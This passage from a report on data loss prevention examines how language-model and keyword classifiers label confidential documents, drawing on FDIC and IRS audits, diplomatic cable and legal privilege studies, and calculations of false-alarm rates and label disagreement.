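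*Privacy Conductor* (2026) uses a similar division of work for medical records. A language model acts as a clinic's records officer and follows a written policy to give each document a sensitivity level and a list of the roles that may receive it. Ordinary software then enforces the label whenever somebody asks for the document. The model never has to judge a particular recipient, but its label records more than whether the document is confidential.

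Researchers testing classifiers on business documents have had to work around a lack of real data. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, Dobrovolskyi (2026) trained a version of Qwen, an open model that a company can run on its own computers, to sort documents into seven categories, including financial, medical, confidential and safe. It classified 95.0% of 1,000 artificial documents correctly. Four commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all since superseded, scored 75.4% to 79.9%. The models differed most in false positives. The trained model flagged 2% of safe documents, while the commercial ones flagged 22.4% to 63.2%.

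The comparison favours the trained model because it had learned these categories from 78,358 examples, more than half written by GPT-4, while the commercial models had only a shared set of instructions. The original Qwen model scored 86.3%, so most of the trained model's ability was there before the extra training. Two people rechecked 200 of the test documents and disagreed with some of the official answers. After those answers were corrected and five unclear cases removed, the trained model's accuracy on the sample was 90.8%.

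The trained model identified all 100 confidential documents, while a set of 48 regular expressions found none. This looks even better than its other results, but it is weaker evidence because the category leans heavily on military and intelligence material. Such documents, some of them marked "TOP SECRET", are easier to tell from safe text than a draft budget is from a final one. Dobrovolskyi used artificial documents because no public collection of genuine ones was available. The model scored 93.8% in a second test on 500 documents from public datasets, but that test had no confidential category.

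*To Redact, or not to Redact* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) used 4,502 sentences from the files of two Clinton White House officials. The task was to find sentences that US law lets an agency withhold because they record advice or opinions from before a decision. Later researchers, not the White House, labelled the sentences and marked 29% as protected.

With a one-line question and no examples, a small Qwen model found 46% of the protected sentences (its recall), and 71% of the sentences it flagged were protected (its precision). When the researchers had it reason in steps and showed it five sentences like those it had got wrong, recall rose to 80% but precision fell to 54%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, got almost the same result from the one-line question alone. BERT, which an earlier team had trained on sentences from these papers, had 71% recall and 73% precision. Larooij and Graus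 prefer the higher recall because failing to redact a sensitive passage is worse than redacting too much. A company that wanted to block messages automatically might prefer BERT's balance.

BERT's figures may overstate its performance, because its training and test sentences came from the same two officials' files. Earlier work on the papers found that results shifted when a classifier was trained on one official's or reviewer's documents and tested on another's. A language model that needs no training avoids some of that problem. The labels also made the task easier, because they marked only sentences that would be protected in any context. Sentences the models flagged often combined a first-person word with a verb of opinion, such as "I recommend". A model can find that wording in the text itself, but no such wording marks a walk-away price.

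Neither test used labels that an organization had given its own files in everyday work. Zainab and colleagues used such labels, but for diplomatic cables, and the only language models they tried were BERT and its close relatives. Companies rarely release their confidential documents to researchers, so there is still very little public evidence on how well a current language model matches a company's own labels.

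## Why do leak detectors raise so many false alarms?

Hart and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged only 0.46% of public documents, yet an organization that runs DLP software can get thousands of alerts a day. One reason for false alarms is that leaks are rare, so even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Another is that employees often send confidential information to people who are allowed to have it, and software that only reads the text can't tell this from a leak.

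Companies seldom publish records of their alerts. Some of the best public evidence comes from inspectors general, the independent auditors inside US government agencies.

### One reviewer for 604,178 alerts

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at US banks and holds sensitive records about the banks and their customers. Its DLP system monitors outgoing email, web uploads, network printers, and copying to removable media such as USB drives. Each division sets its own keywords and rules, according to *Controls over Separating Personnel's Access to Sensitive Information* (2017), an evaluation by the FDIC's Office of Inspector General. One rule flags any document containing "SIFI", short for "systemically important financial institution", when somebody emails it outside the agency. Like other keyword rules, it would also catch harmless messages that mention the term.

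The FDIC's system raised 604,178 alerts in the six months to the end of February 2016, according to FDIC OIG's *The FDIC's Process for Identifying and Reporting Major Information Security Incidents* (2016). About 389,000 were for files copied to removable media, 106,000 for email and web uploads, and 109,000 for internal folders that too many people could open. Staff referred 91 of the alerts for further investigation.

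The ratio of 91 to 604,178 doesn't measure the system's precision, because nobody looked at most of the alerts about removable media. The FDIC had one person reviewing alerts, who would have had about six seconds for each even if they did nothing else for eight hours every weekday. Staff therefore checked USB alerts only for people who had recently left the agency, because they thought those people were the most likely to take data.

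FDIC OIG gives several reasons for the volume. The FDIC began monitoring removable media in September 2015, when its staff used them routinely and with few restrictions. The agency also had no common standards for classifying its data, which the system's manager thought limited how well the divisions could choose keywords and patterns.

The software did flag serious cases. FDIC OIG's *The FDIC's Response, Reporting, and Interactions with Congress Concerning Information Security Incidents* (2018) examined eight incidents in which departing employees took sensitive information. The software had flagged all eight, but staff discovered the downloads 4 to 68 days later, in every case after the employee had left. These are only the cases that came to light, so we can't use them to estimate what share of leaks the software flagged. An alert about a leak by somebody who stayed at the agency could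 easily have gone unread among the other USB alerts.

### What the tax agency's system caught and missed

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Its report *While the Data Loss Prevention Solution Is Being Developed* (2014) covers a trial in which data loss prevention software monitored unencrypted outgoing email without blocking it. The software looked for numbers formatted like Social Security numbers that appeared with a phrase such as "SSN".

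The trial produced 1,903 alerts between June 2012 and December 2013, and the auditors checked a random sample of 105. IRS staff had correctly treated 30 of these as potential incidents, and the auditors thought the staff should have referred four more. By that count, about a third of the sampled alerts deserved a closer look. Some of those were unencrypted emails to the right person, not leaks in the ordinary sense.

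The rule required a keyword, which probably prevented many false alarms, since some ZIP codes also have nine digits, but it missed Social Security numbers that had a different label. Four major IRS databases label them "TIN", for taxpayer identification number, and the software caught none of the auditors' 43 test emails that used this label. It caught 28 of 32 other test emails that fitted its rule. In the remaining four, the keyword was in a spreadsheet's comment box, which that version of the software couldn't read.

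Staff also told the software to ignore some kinds of alert. One exception covered the automatic notices the IRS mail server generated when it couldn't deliver an email. TIGTA objected that an undelivered email may still have reached the recipient's mail server with a taxpayer's details in it. In another case, staff dismissed an alert because the message contained no Social Security number, and wrote a rule to ignore similar messages. They later agreed with the auditors that someone should have followed up on the alert.

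In May 2015 the IRS put the part of the system that checks outgoing traffic into regular use, and it began blocking matching emails and telling senders why. Two other parts, for stored files and for data in use on employees' computers, were still not running in 2019. According to TIGTA's *The First Phase of the Data Loss Prevention Solution Is Working* (2019), the IRS then added other taxpayer numbers to the rules in 2016 and payment card numbers in 2018, and made exceptions for data and websites that kept causing false alarms. The software handled the auditors' 30 test emails as expected.

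In the first two weeks of May 2018, the IRS system recorded 1,561 incidents. Auditors hand-picked 56 of them and found that staff had handled every one correctly. This is good evidence that staff handle incidents well, but the audit doesn't report how many of the 1,561 were false alarms, and a sample chosen that way couldn't reliably estimate that number.

TIGTA's *Actions Need to Be Taken to Improve the Data Loss Prevention Solution* (2024) looked at deliberate theft. Despite the DLP system, a contractor had stolen the tax information of thousands of the wealthiest Americans and given it to a news organization. The auditors got invented taxpayer data out of the network, though the published report redacts their method. They recommended stricter rules, and the IRS agreed.

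The IRS system recorded about 445,000 incidents in 2023, 27% more than in 2022. They include unprotected data in storage as well as data that somebody was sending or using. TIGTA doesn't say how many of them were real problems. The number may have risen because staff handled data less carefully, or just because the software scanned more files.

### Misidentified content and permitted transfers

The IRS and the FDIC used "false positive" differently. TIGTA gives the example of the IRS's software mistaking a nine-digit ZIP code for a Social Security number. The IRS had a separate category, "nonincident", for cases such as an employee emailing their own personal details to a private address. The FDIC's example of a false positive was an employee copying data to a USB drive for legitimate work. Such an alert counted as false even if the software was right that the data was sensitive.

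These are two different errors. With misidentified content, the software mistakes harmless text for confidential information, such as an order number for one of Marlow Dairy's account numbers. With a permitted transfer, the software correctly recognizes confidential information, but the sender is allowed to send it to that recipient, as with the $84 offer to Marlow. None of the audits counts the two errors separately, so they don't show which is more common.

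Sometimes officials disagree about whether a transfer was permitted. IRS staff had emailed taxpayers' details to outsiders such as tax preparers without encryption. The agency's privacy office did not count such an email as a disclosure if it reached the intended recipient. TIGTA argued that it should count, because somebody could intercept the email and IRS policy already forbade sending it. The IRS refused to change its criteria. An alert about one of these emails could therefore be correct under one office's definition and a false alarm under the other's.

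The FDIC had a similar argument about one of its eight cases. A specialist at its office in Gainesville, Florida, copied more than 1,200 documents to a personal USB drive, some of them on their last day of work. The software found over 90,000 possible Social Security numbers in the files, and staff confirmed at least 10,000 different ones. Nobody disputed that the files were sensitive, but the specialist had been allowed to use them at work. The chief information officer believed that the specialist had poor computer skills and had copied them by accident while saving personal files.

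The FDIC OIG doubted this explanation. The employee had a master's degree in IT management and had made separate folders on the drive for personal and FDIC documents. The auditors considered the employee's access unauthorized from the day the employee left. The disagreement was about the employee's intentions and the seriousness of the incident, so better recognition of Social Security numbers would not have settled it.

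### How rare leaks lower precision

Even a leak detector that rarely flags harmless messages can swamp reviewers with false alarms when nearly all messages are harmless. In Hart and colleagues' tests, the software caught an average of 98.4% of private documents and wrongly flagged 0.46% of public ones. At those rates, if a company sent 100,000 messages and one in every 1,000 was a leak, the software would catch about 98 leaks and wrongly flag about 460 harmless messages.

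The company then has 100 leaks and 99,900 other messages. The software catches about 98 of the leaks (98.4% of 100) and wrongly flags about 460 other messages (0.46% of 99,900). Of these 558 alarms, 98 are real leaks, so the precision is about 18%.

The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, is:

precision = *br* ÷ (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The table keeps the error rates the same and changes only how common leaks are.

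| Share of messages that are leaks | Real leaks flagged | Other messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 24,600 | 345 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 984 | 455 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98 | 460 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 460 | 2% |

Hart and colleagues assumed that a quarter of traffic was secret, as in the top row. At that share, their error rates give almost perfect precision. A quarter of a company's documents may be sensitive, but far fewer of its messages are leaks. One in 1,000 is also an assumption. The audits can't provide the real share, because no agency checked a random sample of the messages that raised no alarm.

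If one message in every 1,000 is a leak, 100,000 messages contain 100 leaks. To reach 90% precision, the software could wrongly flag only about 11 of the other 99,900. That is a false positive rate of about 0.011%, roughly a fortieth of the 0.46% that Hart and colleagues achieved. Even 0.46% may be optimistic for ordinary email, because it comes mostly from tests on web pages.

A second check on the flagged messages could help a lot, because leaks are much more common among them than among messages overall. Suppose a language model checks all 558, keeps 90% of the real leaks and dismisses 90% of the false alarms. About 89 leaks and 46 false alarms remain, so precision rises to about 66%, but the company misses another ten leaks. The gain would be smaller if the model tended to make the same mistakes as the original detector, which is likely when both read the same text.

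### What perfect text recognition would leave

The calculation so far treats every confidential message as a leak. Suppose instead that 1,000 of the 100,000 messages contain confidential information, and that 900 of these go to people allowed to see it. The other 100 are leaks. The table compares a program with Hart and colleagues' error rates to one that never misjudges whether a text is confidential. Both programs use only the text.

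| | Tested error rates | Perfect text recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks flagged | 98 | 100 |
| Permitted transfers flagged | 886 | 900 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 455 | 0 |
| Precision | 7% | 10% |

Nine out of ten alarms are still false with perfect recognition. It removes all 455 alarms caused by misidentified content but adds 14 about permitted transfers, because the program now recognizes confidential information it used to miss.

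The ratio of nine permitted transfers to each leak is invented, and the real ratio surely varies between companies. For many it may be much higher, since sending quotations to customers, contracts to lawyers and accounts to auditors is ordinary business. Whatever the ratio, if a program judges only the text, its precision can't exceed the share of confidential messages that are leaks, unless the leaked texts happen to differ from the others. A better language model would get closer to this limit, but the program would need information about whether the recipient was supposed to get the message to exceed it.

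Identifying content more accurately would still help. At the IRS, for example, a better detector could recognize a ZIP code from the address around it and catch a Social Security number labelled "TIN". For data that should almost never leave in unencrypted email, permitted transfers may be so rare that a detector could raise few false alarms just by recognizing the content.

### Too many alarms to read

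Alert fatigue sets in when people get so many alarms that they stop giving each one proper attention. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the 558 alarms from 100,000 messages take over 46 hours. A company sending that many messages a day would need about six full-time reviewers, who would spend more than four-fifths of their time on false alarms.

Blocking messages automatically saves reviewers time but inconveniences everyone else, because the software would stop 460 legitimate messages along with the 98 leaks. This is a good reason to start in log-only mode, as the UK's Department for Work and Pensions requires. But in that mode, an alert often arrives after the data has gone. The FDIC had this problem with departing employees, and an evaluation by its Office of Inspector General found that reviews of their activity still often happened after they had left. At least 43% of the contractors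 who left in the year to September 2016 did not get such a review.

Surveys suggest that many organizations have similar trouble. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, surveyed 433 IT and security professionals for *DLP in the AI Era* (2026). Of the respondents who had experienced data loss, only 16% said that DLP had blocked their most significant incident before the data left. False positives and pressure from the business limit how strictly organizations enforce their rules, according to the report. Only 29% of respondents could routinely produce a report of the sensitive data sent to generative AI tools over 30 days.

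The survey's sponsor, Jazz, sells a replacement for conventional DLP and calls rule-based DLP "broken". Another security vendor, Netskope, commissioned an earlier DLP survey, which the Cloud Security Alliance ran in late 2022 with 2,673 responses. Both companies had a commercial interest in the subject, though sponsorship doesn't make the answers false.

The 16% also isn't a detection rate, because it records what people remembered or believed about one incident each, and nobody checked their answers against logs. The question also makes failures more likely to be reported, because a leak that the software stopped is less likely to become an organization's most significant incident. An organization whose DLP had stopped every leak might not have reported any data loss. The figure concerns missed leaks, so we can't learn from it how many alarms were false. To measure that, a company would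 have to investigate a random sample of its alerts, checking who received the data in each case and whether they were allowed to have it.

The FDIC reduced its alerts by restricting who could copy files, without making its software better at recognizing confidential content. From March 18, 2016, employees and contractors could no longer copy files to removable media unless a division or office director approved an exception. By late June, only 6% of network accounts had permission. The FDIC OIG reports that the restriction substantially reduced the number of incidents the system flagged. The agency still had to decide which staff needed removable media for their work, but it no longer had to judge the files everyone else would have copied.

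## Do an organization's own labels agree well enough to learn from?

The calculation for a program that never misjudges a text assumed that every text has one correct label. But employees assign the labels, and they work quickly and don't always agree. A classifier learns their mistakes along with their knowledge, and its test scores depend on the same labels.

Diplomats and lawyers have produced some of the largest collections of such labels. Diplomats mark each message they send with a level of secrecy, and lawyers in a lawsuit decide which of their client's documents they may withhold from the other side.

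### Nearly a million diplomatic cables

The closest to a full-scale test uses cables that the US State Department sent between 1973 and 1978. Souza, Coelho and colleagues trained classifiers on 981,083 of them (*Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, 2016). The National Archives had officially released these cables. Other studies used WikiLeaks cables, which made up perhaps 5% or 6% of the cables from their period.

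The official who drafted a cable chose its marking. "Secret" was for information that could be expected to cause serious damage to national security, and "Confidential" for information that could cause lesser damage. "Limited Official Use" had no such definition. The remaining cables were "Unclassified".

The classifiers used six features of each cable: the words in its body, its subject line, keywords from a standard list, codes for countries and topics, the sender and recipient, and the State Department office responsible. All six were available before the cable went out. For each feature, the software counted how often each word or code appeared. Seven kinds of classifier then voted on the marking, and two of the votes counted double. The researchers split the cables at random into three parts and tested the classifiers on each part after training them on the other two.

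They tried four ways of drawing the line between restricted and open cables.

| Restricted | Open | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Official Use, Confidential, Secret | Unclassified | 90% | 89% |
| Confidential, Secret | Unclassified, Limited Official Use | 78% | 84% |
| Secret | All others | 62% | 80% |
| Confidential, Secret | Unclassified, with Limited Official Use left out | 92% | 93% |

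The abstract describes the result in the first row as 90% of classified cables found, with fewer than 11% false positives. That 11% is the share of flagged cables that were unclassified. The classifiers flagged 19% of all unclassified cables, a much higher error rate than Hart and colleagues reported. Precision stayed high because 62.5% of the cables in the experiment were classified. At the same error rates, precision would fall to about 5% if only one cable in a hundred were classified.

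The collection also contained fewer routine messages than diplomats sent. Archivists had discarded many cables about visas, personnel and finance, and the researchers left out cables with no keywords, most of which were unclassified.

### How much the text contributed

Words in the body were the most useful single feature. A classifier using them alone found 88% of the restricted cables with 87% precision, and adding the other five features raised each figure by only two percentage points.

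A classifier using only the sender and recipient found 95% of the restricted cables, but a third of the cables it flagged were unclassified. This is hardly better than flagging every cable, which would have found all the restricted ones, with 37.5% of the flagged cables unclassified. The sender and recipient were informative in a few channels. For example, 671 of the 723 cables to Washington from the delegation at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks were Secret.

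The additional features helped more with identifying Secret cables. The classifier found 36% of them using the body alone and 62% using all the features. But some of the keywords already reflected a judgement about sensitivity. The State Department had created "CAT-C", for instance, for certain communications involving its most senior officials, and 87% of the cables with that keyword were Secret. A paragraph that an employee pastes into a chatbot doesn't come with a keyword like that.

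The body text of the cables may also have revealed some labels. Souza and colleagues describe removing punctuation and common words but don't mention removing classification markings, and at least one cable they discuss shows its original classification in its text. Zainab and colleagues found that such markings could raise accuracy to 99%. The classifiers trained on the 1970s cables did much worse than that, so most of those cables probably didn't reveal their label so plainly.

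These figures don't show how much the recipient matters in detecting a leak, because nobody had labelled any cable as going to the wrong place.

### Errors in the labels

Cables marked Limited Official Use were hard to distinguish from those with other markings. Leaving them out raised both recall and precision above 90%. Officials had no common test for applying the marking, so similar cables could easily end up with different markings. A company with an "Internal" label and no rule for using it should expect the same problem.

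Other errors were mistakes by people. Among the unclassified cables that the program rated most likely to be classified, Souza and colleagues found hundreds with the wrong marking in the database. One reported that the Japanese government was sensitive about American inspections of its nuclear facilities. Some cables had arrived as secret and gone on to another post as unclassified, including a report of what Lebanese Christian leaders had said about ceasefire talks. In other cases the drafter had apparently underrated how sensitive the contents were. An unclassified cable from Cyprus passed on what a confidential informant had said about the kidnapping of the president's son. Experts with security clearances thought this information would have been highly sensitive at the time.

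The researchers also showed two experts cables on which the program and the official marking disagreed, with the marking hidden. The experts agreed with the program more often than with the marking, which suggests that a classifier can correct some of the mistakes in its own training labels. However, the paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed with the program, and they were judging the cables about forty years later.

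Some of the program's errors were real misses. A cable from Cairo, marked Secret, reported hotel reservations for a Mr. Young and a Dr. Nilson for one week from April 24 and said that somebody would meet them on arrival. The text doesn't explain the marking, but a trip can be secret because of who is travelling and why. Even a better program could not have told from the text that this one was.

In 2016 Souza and colleagues knew of no controlled experiment on how far officials agree about what to classify. The nearest thing was the review of Hillary Clinton's emails as secretary of state, in which government reviewers decided that 6.9% of the emails contained classified information that she and her aides had not treated as classified. That could reflect carelessness or disagreement between two groups of experienced officials. The review also couldn't show how often Clinton's staff treated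 unclassified information as classified, because it didn't cover messages they had kept on secure systems.

### Lawyers' decisions on privilege

*The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (2019), on software that helps officials check records before release, calls privilege review the most closely related task outside government. Before a company hands over documents in discovery, its lawyers label the ones it may withhold under attorney-client privilege. A mistake can reveal the company's legal strategy to its opponent, so the lawyers have good reason to be careful.

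In one review of 8,715,165 documents, lawyers labelled 536,788 (6%) as privileged. *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms* (Gronvall, Keeling and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of finding them. A list of more than 5,500 keywords, including the names of lawyers and law firms, found 94.7% of the privileged documents, but only 20% of the documents it flagged were privileged. A classifier that counted words found 57% of the privileged documents at a precision of 50%, and less than 5% at a precision of 75%.

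At about the same recall as the keyword list, the classifier's precision was only 10%. The comparison may favour the keywords, because legal teams normally presume documents containing them are privileged, then check. A privileged document without a keyword is easier to overlook, and would then be labelled not privileged. The classifier did find 11,090 privileged documents that contained none of the keywords. Gronvall and colleagues describe another case in which a classifier found more than 100 documents that the legal team had missed because it left a law firm off its list.

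A classifier trained to find one company's privileged documents can fail on another's, even though the legal definition of privilege is much the same from case to case. In *An Empirical Study on Transfer Learning for Privilege Review*, Zhao, Ye and Yang (2021) tested BERT on documents from three lawsuits, two in telecommunications and one in healthcare. When BERT was trained and tested on the same lawsuit, its F1 scores were 0.82, 0.30 and 0.78. The lowest score came from the lawsuit in which only 3.8% of the documents were privileged. When BERT was trained on either telecommunications lawsuit and tested on the healthcare one, it found about 1% of the privileged documents. The lawyers' names, subjects and vocabulary differed between the lawsuits.

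### How often do reviewers agree?

If two reviewers label the same documents separately, the share on which they agree gives a rough idea of how often each is wrong. Suppose that every document has a correct label, that each reviewer gets a share *e* of the documents wrong, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

share of disagreements = 2*e*(1 − *e*)

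If they agree on 90% of documents, *e* is about 5.3%. A perfect classifier tested against one reviewer's labels would seem to be wrong on about 5% of documents, because the reviewer mislabeled that many. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of agreement.

| Reviewers agree on | Each reviewer is wrong on | Highest accuracy a perfect classifier could score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6% | 97.4% |
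| 90% | 5.3% | 94.7% |
| 83% | 9.4% | 90.6% |
| 80% | 11.3% | 88.7% |

A classifier that scored well above this ceiling would probably have learned to copy the reviewer's mistakes.

Labeling errors lower measured recall more when confidential documents are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are confidential and the reviewer mislabels 5.3% of each kind. The reviewer labels about 95 of the confidential documents correctly, but also marks about 48 harmless ones as confidential. A perfect classifier flags the 95 but not the 48, so its recall measured against the reviewer's labels is 95 out of 143, or about two-thirds. A company might therefore reject a classifier that had made no mistakes.

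The ceiling limits the measured score, but the classifier itself can be more accurate than its labels. If a few engineers forget to mark a drawing as confidential, but hundreds of similar drawings have the right label, the classifier will probably follow the majority. More examples help it ignore scattered mistakes like these, but not a mistake that everybody makes.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

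Reviewers seem to share many of their mistakes. *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2010) describes a research exercise that used the emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company. Professional reviewers labelled a sample of the emails, following guidelines from a senior attorney. The organizers gave some documents to reviewers twice and used the level of agreement to estimate how often reviewers were wrong.

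The privilege labels from this exercise allow a check on that method. *Predictive Coding Techniques with Manual Review to Identify Privileged Documents in E-Discovery* (Vinjumur, 2018) reports that 730 emails with their attachments were reviewed twice, and 76 of them received conflicting labels. By that method, agreement of about 90% implies that each reviewer was wrong about 5.5% of the time. But the senior attorney checked a random sample of 223 decisions and overturned 51 of them, or 23%.

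The reviewers disagreed on only 10% of the emails, but if each had been wrong 23% of the time independently, they would have disagreed on about 35%. If the senior attorney was right, two reviewers must have made the same mistake on roughly 18% of the emails. A classifier trained on their labels would learn many of those shared mistakes, and a test on other labels from the same reviewers would count them as correct.

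The exact figures may be off for three reasons. The same person may have reviewed some of the emails both times, which would raise agreement. The exercise oversampled emails that software had picked out as likely to be privileged, and these are probably harder to judge than ordinary ones. The senior attorney could also be wrong.

Vinjumur also compared classifiers trained on different sets of labels. They generally did best with a random selection of emails labelled by ordinary reviewers. They did worse with emails sent to the senior attorney, many of which were sent because reviewers had disagreed or a team had appealed. Expert labels on those emails improved one kind of classifier. The test used only 252 emails, so the differences are uncertain, but a company should probably not train a classifier mainly on its disputed cases.

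### A disagreement with no settled answer

A smaller study, *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (Baron, Sayed and Oard, 2020), shows what reviewers disagree about. Two lawyers who were experts on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, labeled the Clinton White House papers that Larooij and Graus later used to test language models. They marked the paragraphs that an agency could withhold as advice given before a decision.

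Working separately, the two lawyers agreed on 372 of 447 paragraphs, or 83%. Cohen's kappa was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 69 of the 75 disagreements, the second lawyer marked a paragraph as protected that the first would have released.

The lawyers then met and settled every disagreement. The first changed 60 labels and the second changed 15, so measured against the final labels, the first had been wrong on 13% of paragraphs and the second on 3%. The ceiling calculation would have given about 9% for both. It also misses paragraphs that both lawyers misjudged in the same way, and so did their meeting, because they discussed only the paragraphs they disagreed about.

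Many of the disputed paragraphs came from talking points and similar notes for officials about to speak in public. Two federal court rulings from 2018 conflict on whether such notes count as advice given before a decision. The lawyers could not have resolved these disagreements by reading more carefully, because the law itself was unsettled. They could agree on a rule for their own project, and a company can do the same for its own labels. Until it does, the classifier will be learning from labels that follow two incompatible rules.

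The best classifiers in the main tests reached F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.83 when trained and tested on the same lawyer's labels. A support vector machine trained on one lawyer's labels and tested on the other's scored 0.78 in one direction and 0.52 in the other. Marking every paragraph as protected would have scored 0.68 and 0.48, respectively. The training and test paragraphs also came from different files, so a change of subject may explain part of the drop.

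Baron and colleagues suggest training a classifier on lawyers' decisions after a review is finished, then using it to flag documents the lawyers treated differently from similar ones so that a person can check them again. This doesn't require perfect labels. *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* describes a classifier that learns from a reviewer during the review. That should make the reviewer faster, but it could also make the software's suggestions reflect one person's reading of the rules.

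### What over-marking teaches a classifier

People who label documents have a reason to err towards secrecy. An employee who leaves a secret unmarked may get the blame if it leaks, while few people complain about an unnecessary "Confidential". This leads to over-classification, the habit of marking harmless material as secret. According to Souza and colleagues, even Richard Nixon was frustrated that officials used "top secret" so often that it had lost its meaning, and he wanted a new level above it.

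Over-marking is a consistent error, so a classifier can learn it well. Suppose 100 of the supplier's 1,000 sales emails contain prices or terms that it wants to keep from competitors, but the sales team marks all 300 emails that mention a customer by name. A classifier that learned to look for customers' names would match every label and get a perfect test score, even though 200 of the 300 emails it flagged would contain nothing the company wanted to keep from competitors. To discover this, the company would need somebody outside the sales team to relabel a random sample.

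Automatic markings cause a similar problem. Many companies add a confidentiality notice to the bottom of every email, much like the blanket markings that courts discount. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021) note in *CNN Application in Detection of Privileged Documents in Legal Document Review* that employees who aren't lawyers often use such footers on messages that are not privileged. A search for "privileged" or "legal" then returns those messages because of the footer.

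To address this, they trained a classifier on the words around each keyword. On the 8.7 million documents that Gronvall and colleagues had used, it found 90% of the privileged documents containing "legal" with 76% precision, compared with 36% for the keyword alone. In a second lawsuit, its precision at the same recall was only 13%. The results may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers describe removing keywords in footers only from the privileged documents, which would make any remaining footer a clue that a document was not privileged.

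The lawyers had labelled whole documents, which caused the same problem as labelling a whole manual. The researchers had to treat nearly every remaining "legal" in a privileged email as a privileged use of the word, even in a sentence about the legal department's holiday party.

Souza and colleagues propose a system that would apply the predicted marking to each new message unless the sender changed it, and would keep learning from the results. This could reduce careless errors, but if busy officials accepted whatever marking appeared, the next training labels would contain many of the program's own predictions. Any over-marking it had learned would then look like the officials' considered judgement. To avoid this, an organization could ask some employees to label a sample of messages without seeing the prediction.

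### Labels that go out of date

Every cable in the State Department experiment is now public. The 62,312 Secret markings record what officials thought in the 1970s, and none of them accurately describes what the government keeps secret today. A classifier trained on them would flag an old cable about the arms talks that anyone can read at the National Archives.

The experiment didn't test how quickly such labels become outdated, because the researchers split the cables at random and the classifiers could learn from cables sent in the same week as the test cables. The month and year of a cable didn't help predict its marking, and the overall level of secrecy changed little between Henry Kissinger's time as secretary of state and the first two years of the Carter administration. This suggests officials' habits were fairly stable over those six years, though new subjects could still have caused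 the trouble Hart and colleagues expected.

Privilege can end as well. Gronvall and colleagues cite a legal reference work that lists at least 24 actions and situations that can cancel it. A company that gives up privilege over a document in one lawsuit generally loses it in later ones too. The protection for advice within government agencies lapses after 25 years. Since 2016, an agency must release such advice earlier unless it can foresee harm from the release. Whether harm is foreseeable depends on current events and policies. Baron and colleagues' lawyers ignored the harm test when labelling because the paragraph they were judging did not contain the answer.

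Outdated labels like the one on Marlow's quotation bias a classifier towards secrecy if a company adds markings promptly but seldom removes them. If the supplier has published the prices in 600 of its 1,000 Confidential quotations, most of those examples train the classifier to block public prices. A second reviewer who saw only the documents wouldn't correct the labels, because they would give the same outdated answer as the first.

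## How much does the judgement depend on sender, recipient and purpose?

Even if the supplier's labels showed exactly which prices were still confidential, a program that read only the text of each message would make mistakes about the $84 offer, because the same sentence sometimes goes to Marlow Dairy and sometimes to the wrong company. We can calculate the lowest error rate such a program could reach.

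### The lowest error rate without context

Among messages that contain a particular text *x*, some share *p*(*x*) are leaks. A program given only *x* cannot tell these messages apart. If it lets them all through, it is wrong about the leaks, and if it blocks them all, it is wrong about the rest, a share of 1 − *p*(*x*). Its lowest possible error rate on that text is therefore the smaller of the two shares, min(*p*(*x*), 1 − *p*(*x*)).

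Answering at random doesn't help. If the program blocks the text with probability *q*, its expected error rate is *q*(1 − *p*(*x*)) + (1 − *q*)*p*(*x*). This is a weighted average of the same two shares, so it can't be lower than the smaller one.

The limit for all of a company's messages is the average over all texts, counting each text as often as it occurs:

lowest possible error rate = average of min(*p*(*x*), 1 − *p*(*x*))

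Statisticians call this the Bayes error. It applies to any program, from a keyword rule to the largest language model, because the proof doesn't depend on how the program reaches its answer.

Suppose employees send the sentence about Marlow's price 100 times, and 30 of those messages are leaks. A program that lets them all through is wrong 30 times, and one that blocks them all is wrong 70 times. The text-only rule with the fewest errors therefore lets them all through and misses every leak.

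A company may consider a leak worse than a blocked offer. If a leak does *c* times as much damage, the program should block the text whenever *c* × *p*(*x*) is greater than 1 − *p*(*x*). For Marlow's price, the program should block once a leak does more than about 2.3 times as much damage as a blocked offer. It then catches all 30 leaks but also stops 70 legitimate messages.

### What the recipient adds

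The program can do much better if it also sees the recipient's address. The table divides the same 100 messages by address.

| Address | Permitted messages | Leaks | Best answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At Marlow Dairy | 69 | 6 | Allow | 6 |
| Elsewhere | 1 | 24 | Block | 1 |

The error rate falls from 30% to 7%. The one permitted message to another address went to the supplier's auditor. The six leaks to Marlow quoted the price before the sales manager had approved it, so the program would need the approval record to catch them. An extra fact like this can never raise the lowest achievable error rate, because a program can ignore it.

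The limit is also low when nearly every text is either almost always a leak or almost never one. A private encryption key hardly ever belongs in an outgoing email, and a canteen menu can go to anyone. A text-only classifier may be good enough for material like this.

But the limit can also be low because leaks are rare. It is never higher than the base rate of leaks, because a program that raises no alarms is wrong only about the leaks. In the earlier example of perfect text recognition, if every confidential text had the same one-in-ten chance of being a leak, the limit would be 0.1%, and a program could reach it while missing every leak.

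### The five parameters of contextual integrity

The theory of contextual integrity lists the facts to add. Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) describes two kinds of norm that a setting can have. The first governs what kind of information is appropriate there. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005), a commentary on the article, gives the example of medicine, where it is appropriate to share details of your physical condition but not your salary. The second governs how the information may travel onwards.

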